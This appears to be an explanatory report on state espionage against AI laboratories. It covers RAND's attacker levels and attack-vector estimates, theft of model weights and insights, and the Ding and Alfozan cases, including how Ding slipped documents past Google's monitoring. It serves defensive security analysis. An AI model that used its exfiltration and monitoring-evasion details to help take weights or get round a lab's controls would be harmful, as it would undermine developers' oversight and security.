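# Chinese and Russian Espionage Against AI Laboratories and the Theft of Model Weights

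## What is there to steal at an AI laboratory, and what kinds of spying could reach it?

AI laboratories are the companies and research institutes that build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Espionage against them means secretly taking a model, or the knowledge of how to build one, for a foreign state or a competitor. Most of the leading laboratories are American. China and Russia have large intelligence services with a long history of stealing foreign technology.

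Frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, are expensive to train. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training produces a set of computer files, and copying them costs almost nothing. A laboratory also holds designs, code, data and a great deal of unwritten know-how, and a spy who can reach one of these often cannot reach the rest.

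### What a laboratory holds

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what should follow. Its weights are the numbers inside that calculation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly published models, describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly on thousands of chips until the predictions improve. OpenAI describes the result as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

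A thief who has the weights needs two more things to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The other is the model's architecture, or design, which specifies its layers (the successive steps of the calculation), their sizes and how they connect. The architecture is harder to guard than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many people at a laboratory have to know it to do their jobs. A thief who has the weights may not need to steal it, since they might be able to work it out from the way the weights are arranged. A thief who steals only the architecture still has to pay to train the model, because the architecture doesn't include the values of the weights.

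Algorithmic insights are the know-how for building and training models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, counts new architectures among them, so the two categories overlap. Its other examples include methods for cleaning training data, rules that predict how much a model will gain from being larger, ways to run a finished model more cheaply, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. This last technique is part of post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that a growing share of improvements comes from this stage.

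Insights are found in code, design documents, chat messages, slides for management and people's memories. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. Others fit into a few sentences, and participants in a May 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even very important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, so a developer with the newest methods could match last year's result with roughly a third of the computing power. But to use a stolen insight, a thief needs chips, data and capable engineers, or a buyer who has them. Some insights also lose their advantage within weeks because other people discover them independently.

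Source code records in detail how the laboratory trains and runs its models, but it does not contain the trained models themselves. It is kept in shared repositories and on developers' own machines. Someone who steals only the code can study the laboratory's methods and look for security flaws to use in a later break-in.

Training data is bulky (GPT-4's was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes), and much of it is not secret, because laboratories collect it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A rival that stole it and had the chips to train on it would save the labour of collecting and cleaning it. The data a laboratory commissions for itself, such as expert-written answers, and the record of what it chose to leave out are probably more valuable.

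A laboratory's plans are the least technical target. They include which model comes next, how many chips it will use, and when it will be released, and they can be found in e-mails, budgets and meetings. A competing company or government can use them to decide where to spend its own money, and a spy can use them to time a theft. Plans of the security system are also a target, and RAND recommends that laboratories facing state attackers treat the details of how they protect their weights as sensitive information.

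### Why weights are unusual

Model weights are a finished product, so a thief with enough chips and the code to run them can use them immediately. Most other stolen technology takes more work to use. Someone who steals drawings of a jet engine, for example, still needs a factory, the right alloys and skilled machinists to build it.

The thief also escapes the owner's supervision. A laboratory that sells access to a model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy in someone else's data centre, where the new holder can retrain the model to drop its refusals. The owner cannot get the copy back, and the thief can copy it again. Because the original stays in place, the owner may not see that anything was taken. RAND counts one, or perhaps two, irretrievable leaks of leading models by 2024. It cites the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and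 a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

The exception is an open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights for download, so a spy has no need to steal them.

Some of these properties also help the defender. Two terabytes fits easily on a disk, but nobody could memorise that much data or read it out over the phone. Moving it out of a building or a network, which security specialists call exfiltration, gives the defender something to look for. Most staff don't need access to the file, since they can use the model through software that returns only its answers. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than an architecture or a data set. A thief also gets only the model as it was on the day of the theft, while its owner goes on to train the next one.

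### One set of weights, from training to the user

Suppose a laboratory trains a new model in a cloud company's data centre. During the run, the weights are spread over the memory of thousands of chips. The software periodically saves all the weights to disk as a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. Many people are already close to the weights. Research engineers watch the run, other engineers maintain the software that assigns work to the machines, and the cloud company's technicians replace parts that fail. Outside suppliers made the chips and wrote much of the code.

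From there the weights go into storage. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's security arrangements as of June 2024. Its research machines ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and could send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. Researchers needed approval from more than one person to access storage containing weights, and that permission expired after a set time. GPT-4 suggested which access rights to give employees, and people checked its suggestions.

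Researchers then adapt, test and compress the model, and much of this work produces more files of weights. Staff begin to use the model inside the company. When the model is ready for the public, the laboratory copies the weights to inference servers, the machines that answer users' questions. These servers have to be reachable from the internet at all hours, so the laboratory cannot use the simplest protection, which is to keep them in a locked room with no network connection. Users send and receive text without getting access to the weights, but with enough answers they can train an imitation of the model, a practice known as distillation. In 2024 The Decoder reported an OpenAI proposal to keep weights encrypted until they load onto the chip, so that only authorised chips could decrypt them.

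Sometimes a copy of the weights leaves the developer altogether. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos shared by researchers from three American nuclear weapons laboratories. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the model, o3, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. By August the laboratory was running o3 on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The delivery shows that a frontier model's weights are compact enough to carry in briefcases. It also left the security of one copy dependent on another organisation's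 guards, staff and computers.

Laboratories also hold copies of the weights that nobody planned to keep. RAND lists backups, checkpoints left over from training, and files that a researcher copied for a week and forgot. The security team may not know that these copies exist. Uber, for example, kept database backups containing customer data in a less secure environment meant for non-production work, and attackers found them there. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was neither necessary nor feasible.

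### How spying reaches these things

Human intelligence is information that an intelligence service gets through people. The service may recruit an employee, plant one of its own people, threaten someone, or get an engineer talking under a false pretext. These methods suit anything that people know or can give others access to, including insights, architectures and plans.

Signals intelligence in the narrow sense is information that an intelligence service gets by intercepting communications or electronic emissions, such as phone calls, e-mail in transit, and the faint radio signals that equipment gives off. The broad sense also includes state hacking, in which a government's operators break into computers. Interception collects what passes along a line, while a hacker inside a machine can search it and take what is stored there. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought that stray emissions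 carry far too little information to reveal a whole set of weights, but a key that unlocks the weights is short enough to leak that way.

An invented case shows how these methods combine. A researcher at a conference has dinner with a man who says he is a headhunter. The researcher complains about work and mentions, by name, an old backup server that still holds last month's checkpoints. The man works for a foreign intelligence service, which already reads the messages of a small contractor that maintains the laboratory's backup systems. One of those messages contains a password. The service's hackers use it to log in to the server the researcher named and copy the checkpoints over several weeks. If the researcher had not named the server, the hackers would have had to search a large network even with the password, and might have set off an alarm.

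Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that real campaigns typically combine several techniques. Stealing know-how can take far fewer steps. If the researcher had described a new training method over dinner, that conversation would have been enough. Unsurprisingly, participants in the Brass-Gershovich workshop ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat to insights.

### Who the thief is working for

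Very different people could steal the same files. A state intelligence service acts on a government's orders and with its money. China's main civilian intelligence service is the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Russia has the SVR for foreign intelligence, the GRU for military intelligence and the FSB for domestic security.

A company can also steal for its own commercial reasons while its government knows, or prefers not to know, and does nothing to stop it. The government may benefit later without having ordered the theft. The US Department of Justice has accused the Chinese firm Huawei of using its ordinary business with American companies to steal trade secrets, but even a conviction would not establish that the Chinese state had directed the thefts.

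An employee may also take files to found a start-up or win a better job at a rival. Such a person is an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access. Insiders work for states as well, sometimes without realising it, because recruiters can lie about who they work for. RAND points out that an intelligence service will often invent an identity and a cause to suit the target's beliefs. An engineer who thinks they are selling documents to a competitor may be supplying China's Ministry of State Security (MSS).

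The difference matters for defence because a lone employee has none of a state's resources, and RAND's scale of attackers accordingly places insiders and industrial spies below the leading state services. It matters just as much for interpreting evidence, because a laptop full of stolen documents looks the same in all these cases. Investigators need proof of instructions, payments or contacts with officials to tell them apart, and the thief's nationality or next employer is a poor substitute.

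American prosecutors have to face this question because the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two offences. Theft of trade secrets covers stealing for anyone's commercial benefit, while economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. RAND lists Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer accused of taking confidential documents for China, as an example of "candidate placement", the practice of training agents and steering them into sensitive jobs. In 2012 a federal judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage.

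## How capable are state intelligence services against an AI laboratory?

A state intelligence service can attack an AI laboratory with every method a criminal gang can use, and with some that gangs lack. The effect of these extra methods on its chances of success is hard to estimate, because services rarely disclose whether their operations succeeded or failed. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and gives rough estimates of how likely an operation at each level is to succeed with each of 38 methods.

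### The five levels

RAND defines each level by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The figures are approximate upper limits.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Skills and starting position | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | Limited professional experience; no infrastructure | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Broadly capable in security; own infrastructure | Individual professional hacker |
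| OC3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Experienced professionals; major infrastructure for attacks | Well-known criminal gang, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Hackers, intelligence officers and other specialists; vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored group |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | Expertise years ahead of public knowledge; access built up over decades | A top state's highest-priority operation |

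OC3 also includes insiders. A disgruntled senior researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a ten-person gang but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups the two because stopping either would cost a laboratory about the same.

The "years ahead" expertise at OC5 has historical precedent. Academics published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, in the late 1980s. IBM had found it by 1974, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence service, already knew about it by then.

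RAND estimates that each of the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. American figures make this plausible. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to leaked documents that RAND cites, though the total doesn't show how large each one was. The Pentagon's 2020 budget for cyber operations was at least $3.7 billion. An OC5 operation that spent its full $1 billion would cost more than a quarter of that, though spread over several years.

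### The 38 methods

RAND groups the methods, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories. Four of these categories, with 15 vectors in total, are ordinary hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the laboratory's machines, usually by exploiting a flaw in their software (four vectors). They can misuse genuine logins, for example by tricking an employee or guessing a password (four). They can break the system that checks logins and permissions (four), or get round it by finding a forgotten copy of the weights or a badly configured database (three).

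Five attack vectors are specific to AI, including distillation and hiding malicious code in the machine-learning software a laboratory uses. Three more involve unusual access to data or networks: wiretapping, collecting stray signals from equipment, and gaining digital access to computers with no outside connection. Seven are physical, ranging from a malicious USB device to a military takeover of the site. Three go through suppliers. The last five are human intelligence: bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, pressuring the organisation itself, and using access the organisation has approved.

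RAND included an attack method if it found evidence that it had been used successfully in the real world, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge. It also included a few advanced state methods because several experts said they knew of secret cases, which outsiders cannot check.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors for stealing algorithmic insights, in the same nine categories. Six are new, including drawing information out of staff in conversation, approaching former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts judged several vectors feasible even for an OC1 attacker, because these rely mostly on the defender's carelessness.

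### How likely each method is to succeed

The estimates for model weights come from 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. RAND asked them to score the attack vectors, invited corrections to draft results, then held workshops where they could argue in person. Each final score, from 1 to 5, represents a range of probabilities. Four of the 38 rows show how much the vectors differ.

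| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

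An amateur has roughly even odds of tricking an employee, and a good criminal gang succeeds about as reliably as a state. The state's advantage is much larger in wiretapping and in placing agents. RAND estimates that OC3 attackers have a better than 80 per cent chance of succeeding with two of the 38 vectors, OC4 attackers with nine, and OC5 attackers with 20. Nine vectors get the lowest score at every level up to OC3 and a higher one at OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text gives the total as eight). They include candidate placement, armed break-ins and attacks on specially protected hardware.

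RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so these percentages are not the chance of stealing a model. If a theft takes three independent steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole operation succeeds only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Repeated attempts raise the odds. Three independent attempts with a 40 per cent chance each give a 78 per cent chance that at least one works. But real attempts are seldom independent, since a failed one may alert the laboratory, and whatever stopped it may stop the next.

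RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic, widely available security, plus any particular defence that a given attack vector is meant to defeat. A well-defended laboratory should do better than the table suggests. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to use a method, given its cost and risk, which probably explains why even an OC5 operation scores only 20–40 per cent for a military takeover.

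### What a state has that a gang lacks

One advantage state services have is a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Criminals can also find zero-days or buy them, at prices RAND puts between $10,000 and $2.5 million. RAND gives an OC3 operation a 60–80 per cent chance of finding and using one, but only a 20–40 per cent chance of having them "at scale", compared with more than 80 per cent at OC5. A laboratory with several layers of defence may withstand an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can break through layer after layer, including the monitoring software that should raise the alarm.

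States can use the law to build a stock of software flaws. China compels companies to pass the flaws they find to the state, according to Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for its own use. A flaw can stay useful for years. A 2017 RAND study found that a median of five years passed before an outsider discovered the same one.

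Private companies also sell these tools. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its customers a way to break into any iPhone without the owner noticing. *Offensive cyber operations on the rise* (CISO Community, 2025) cites the Dutch domestic intelligence service, AIVD, as saying that the number of countries developing offensive cyber operations rose sharply over three years, partly because they could buy commercial spyware.

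A state can also legally order a telephone company on its territory to let it intercept communications, while a gang would have to hack the company or the phones. It can spy on foreigners through companies too. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in the devices it sold. But the gap between states and gangs in supply-chain attacks is smaller than the Crypto AG case suggests. RAND gives an OC3 attacker, such as a cybercrime syndicate, a 60–80 per cent chance of getting in through the services and equipment a company uses.

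Case officers, the intelligence professionals who recruit and manage human sources, have less of an advantage over criminals in simple bribery than in placing an agent. For bribery, RAND gives the same likelihood, 60–80 per cent, to OC3 (cybercrime syndicates) and OC4 (standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions). Placing an agent means finding a suitable person, preparing them for a technical career and waiting for them to be hired and trusted, which could take years. A gang has little reason to invest in a theft so far in the future.

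Gangs also need to make money and stay out of prison. State hackers working from their own country do not risk arrest by its government, and they can keep hidden access to a network until someone asks for the data on it. Their employer has usually paid for the tools already, so, as RAND points out, one more operation costs much less than building the capability from nothing. An OC4 operation with a $10 million budget may therefore use software, stolen passwords and hacked machines that cost far more than that.

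### How far to trust the estimates

The scores are expert judgements, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3, but much less about OC4 and OC5, physical attacks, supply chains and human intelligence. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the attackers and methods that distinguish states from other threats. The experts also disagreed widely about defence. Some thought security designed to stop criminal gangs and insiders would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

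RAND suspects that its figures are too low. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, the known cases make such attacks look rarer and harder than they are. The experts' accounts are a good reason to distrust the public record, but we can't work out from them how large the error is.

RAND's scores for weak attackers are probably the most out of date. In 2024 it gave an OC1 attacker at most a 20 per cent chance of finding and using a zero-day. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that criminals could already get ready-made phishing kits and ransomware, and warns that AI could help less skilled attackers further. By 2026 the security publication Risky Business was telling governments to prepare for a world in which anyone with a desktop computer can run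 a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws. Wider access to such tools erodes the state's lead in hacking, but should have much less effect on its lead in placing agents or getting past guards.

The operational capacity scale rates individual operations rather than countries. The same service might send two junior hackers after one company and spend ten years on another, so calling China "an OC5 country" leaves out how much it wants the target. An AI laboratory faces an OC5 attack only if some government ranks it among its few most important targets. AIVD reported that China stepped up its efforts in 2024 to acquire advanced Western technology and wants to dominate AI, among other fields. A leading laboratory could plausibly be a high priority for China, but AIVD's report isn't evidence that China has started an OC5 operation against one.

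### Where China and Russia fall

No public ranking uses RAND's scale. The nearest substitutes compare national cyber power, which includes a country's defences, industry and laws as well as its spies. *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, assessed 15 states in seven categories, mainly by qualitative judgement. It placed only the United States in the top tier. China and Russia were in the second tier with the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Israel and France, as Verdict reported. The institute thought poor security and weak intelligence analysis held China back. It also judged American offensive capability "probably more developed than that of any other country" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2021), but noted that much of it remained undemonstrated.

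The study drew criticism. In *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*, Beecroft (2021) warned against taking comfort from headlines that put China a decade behind. OODA Loop, a security news site, complained that the study left its assumptions unstated. It also pointed out that the United States had suffered some of the most notable cyberattacks despite its top ranking, which means that being based in a powerful cyber state does not make a laboratory safe.

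Harvard's Belfer Center ranks countries' cyber power using public data. Its 2020 index combined 32 indicators of intent with 27 of capability for 30 countries, and placed the United States first, China second, the United Kingdom third and Russia fourth. Russia overtook the United Kingdom in the *National Cyber Power Index 2022*. According to Sivesind (2022), the centre attributed this largely to greater displays of intent and capability in espionage, destructive attacks and domestic surveillance.

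The index gives higher scores to countries that pursue many goals at once, so it is a poor guide to skill at spying. *Ranking National Cyber Power* (Schneier, 2020) reproduces the 2020 list, which places Israel eleventh, behind the Netherlands and Canada. Few people who follow espionage would rank it that low. According to 24/7 Wall St. (2023), the Belfer Center also acknowledged that countries often hide their true abilities, including in espionage.

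More recent assessments put China higher. The Dutch military intelligence service, MIVD, said in its annual report for 2025 that China's offensive cyber capabilities were on a par with America's. SC Media's *Chinese, US cyber capabilities reportedly on par* links the improvement to a 2024 reorganisation that created a dedicated Cyberspace Force. Shah goes further in the CSIS commentary, arguing that China outpaces the United States in some areas and has hundreds of thousands of trained people. Shah also warns against treating China as invincible and calls for Washington to reverse cuts to its cyber agencies. But the Dutch service, which has no stake in the American budget, reached a similar view of China's offensive strength.

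Together, the rankings leave little doubt that China and Russia can both mount OC4 operations against an AI laboratory, and probably many of them. China very likely also has the people, money and technical skill for OC5. Russia's capacity for OC5 is less certain. It ranks close to China in the older assessments, but its economy is much smaller, and a thousand specialists working for years on one target would take up a larger share of its resources.

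The United States and its allies rank at or near the top of the same lists. IISS called Britain's cyber intelligence, centred on its signals intelligence agency GCHQ, world-class. Many of the best-documented examples of top-level methods are American, because leaks and declassified files exposed them. A leading AI laboratory in Beijing has at least as much reason to worry about foreign intelligence services as one in San Francisco.

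## What can human sources obtain?

People who work at an AI laboratory can pass on almost anything they know or can look up, but few can copy the weights. American prosecutors have brought two detailed cases against engineers at leading AI companies, one at Google and one at OpenAI. Neither has produced public evidence that anyone stole weights.

### Recruiting someone who already works there

A case officer first looks for people with access to what the service wants. Much of the information about who has access is public, since research papers list their authors and engineers describe their jobs on networking sites. The officer then learns what they can about a candidate's debts, opinions, complaints and family, and arranges a meeting under a pretext, perhaps posing as a consultant or an investor.

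An intelligence officer's first requests are usually harmless. The officer might pay well for a short report on published research, then ask for another with a little more detail. The payments get the source used to the arrangement and give the officer something to threaten them with later. By the time the officer asks for a secret, refusing has become awkward. The source then has to hand over the material, which involves meetings or messages that counterintelligence officers may detect.

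Some sources volunteer. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in debt, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered secrets for $50,000. That sum would probably not tempt a senior AI researcher with valuable company shares, but it might tempt a contractor who maintains the machines the researcher uses.

Ideology can motivate a spy more than money does. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in 2001 because she opposed American policy in Latin America. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, so a search of her bag on the way out would have found nothing. A researcher could steal a training method from a laboratory the same way. Recruiters can also exploit a grievance, such as a lost promotion or a belief that the company is being reckless.

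Threats against relatives can coerce people who have no wish to spy. If an engineer's parents live under a government that can take away their jobs, passports or freedom, an official may only need to mention them. The engineer's nationality doesn't show whether anyone has made such a threat or how the engineer would respond. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors before its November 2026 stock-market listing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

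### Getting an agent hired

An intelligence service can also get an agent hired at a lab. RAND thought this was beyond most criminals but well within the reach of the most capable states. The service might steer a promising student towards a career in machine learning, or save time by recruiting an engineer who is already qualified.

Spies can also apply for jobs under false names, using an invented career or a real person's. Anthropic says in its filing that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. Most warnings in such filings, which companies include partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, concern things that might happen. This one is stronger evidence because it describes something that already has. But the passage Constantin quotes doesn't identify who sent the applicants or say whether any were hired. Some may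 not have been after secrets. North Korea has placed many remote IT workers in American companies under false names, largely to collect their salaries.

A false identity suits short-term or remote work better than a long career, which leaves more time for colleagues or background checks to expose it. An agent who uses their own name and real qualifications has much less to hide.

### Going through suppliers and partners

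Laboratories depend on people who work for their suppliers, from cloud technicians to the outside experts who write training data and test models. An intelligence service can identify these suppliers from press releases and job advertisements, then recruit someone at the one with the most useful access and the weakest controls. The laboratory may never have met this person and has to rely on the supplier's vetting.

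An intelligence service can set up its own supplier or use a genuine company that wants to do business with a laboratory. Prospective investors ask about future products, research partners share code, and large customers sometimes want a model installed on their own machines. Each has a legitimate reason to ask for information, so the laboratory's staff may hand it over without breaking any rule.

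### Getting people to talk

Elicitation means drawing out information in what seems like an ordinary conversation. At a conference, an intelligence officer might say something slightly wrong about a training method and wait for an expert to correct it. The officer might also share a supposed secret from another company and hope for one in return. The expert doesn't have to agree to anything in either case, and may never find out who they were talking to.

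Job interviews are especially well suited to eliciting technical knowledge. An interviewer can ask a candidate to describe the hardest problem they have solved, and the candidate will want to impress. An intelligence service can invent the job or work through a real company that is hiring. Paid calls with "industry experts" offer a similar opportunity.

Intelligence services also get close to people through friendship and romance, and suspicions about such relationships can be hard to settle. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later and, citing input from the US government, said his return posed no national security risk, according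 to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*. A Justice Department official later said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing*.

### Which sources could reach the weights

What a source can supply depends more on their job than on how the service found them.

| Source | Know-how | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher with no access to stored weights | Training methods, architectures, plans | Could give hackers a password or tell them where copies are |
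| Engineer who runs training or inference systems | Code, infrastructure, some research methods | Could copy the files or let hackers in |
| Agent hired by the laboratory | Whatever the job exposes, often after a long wait | Same as any employee in that job |
| Technician at a cloud company or other supplier | Usually little about research | Might reach the machines or disks that hold them |
| Expert questioned at a conference or interview | Single insights, plans | Could only reveal details that help a later break-in |

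Even an engineer with access to the weights has to get a very large file past the laboratory's controls. Some laboratories require a second person to approve access, so the engineer would need an accomplice or a convincing excuse. For these reasons, a theft of weights that begins with a human source would probably also involve hacking.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential documents about the systems Google uses to train and run large AI models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), prosecutors told the jury that he got round Google's internal monitoring by pasting text and diagrams into the Notes app on his work laptop and exporting them from there. They said he transferred more than 14,000 files to his personal account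 over about a year. The trial centred on 105 documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets.

The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the confidential material at more than two thousand pages. It covered:

- the design of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which are chips made for AI, and of its systems built on graphics processors
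- the software that lets these chips communicate and combines thousands of them into one supercomputer
- a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines

The list of what Ding took from Google doesn't include any model weights. A rival could learn from the documents how Google builds and runs a data centre for AI, but would still have to buy or make the chips and train its own model. Ding's method wouldn't have worked for weights because the files are too large. His two thousand pages come to about six megabytes, at about three kilobytes per page of plain text and not counting diagrams. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up more than 300,000 times as much space.

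Ding was building a second career in China at the same time. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which Bloomberg Government names as RongShu. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company and acting as its chief executive. He told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. Prosecutors said that while he was in China, he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's headquarters to make it look as if Ding was at work.

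Google found out in December 2023, after Ding had presented his plans at a Chinese technology conference. When it learned of the talk and his company, it cut off his network access. This was about 19 months after he began copying documents and at least seven months after he stopped. Google might have taken longer to notice if he had not needed to advertise for investors. A professional agent has no such need, so this delay may be a poor guide to how long a better-run operation would go undetected.

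Ding pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. They said Google had already published much of the technology in patents and had marked even a cartoon "Confidential". They compared each document to a single piece of a complex puzzle, worth little without the infrastructure on which Google had spent billions of dollars. On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The unanimous verdict took three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). It settled whether the documents were legally trade secrets, but did not establish how much they would have helped a Chinese developer.

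The evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state concerns what he intended to do with the material. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the programmes China uses to attract skilled people. He wrote that he would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. The evidence also showed that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom chips.

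That was enough for economic espionage, which doesn't require a state to have ordered the theft. The Department of Justice's announcement quotes an FBI official as saying that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government". This goes further than the evidence in the announcement, which describes no intelligence officer, payment or instruction behind the thefts. The case looks more like an ambitious engineer offering his services to the state than a state recruiting a spy. The same official called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

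Each count of economic espionage carries a maximum of 15 years in prison, and each count of stealing trade secrets a maximum of 10. At the time of the verdict, the next hearing was a status conference scheduled for 3 February 2026.

According to the Department of Justice, Google's security systems did detect an engineer's activity in a separate case in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. She then allegedly signed a sworn statement that she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside Google. Prosecutors also accuse the defendants of photographing screens to avoid detection. A photograph of a screen leaves no record of a file transfer, but the employee still has to open the document on a computer the company can monitor.

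### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Court filings in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan describe, in unusual detail, an alleged attempt by an employee of a leading AI laboratory to record what its executives said. Alfozan is presumed innocent, and the case does not concern China or Russia.

Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI worked out that the recorder had been there since about 28 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

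The room had no camera at the time. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), citing the criminal complaint, reports that cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. According to the complaint, he had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Some reports give the date of this footage, 5 October, as the day he planted the device. He also allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room.

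The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. Investigators say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build an audio recorder and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

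OpenAI said on 13 October that "at this time" it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement is credible about the items it lists, but it dates from an early stage of the investigation and does not cover the research and plans that people discussed in the room, which a hidden microphone is best suited to capture.

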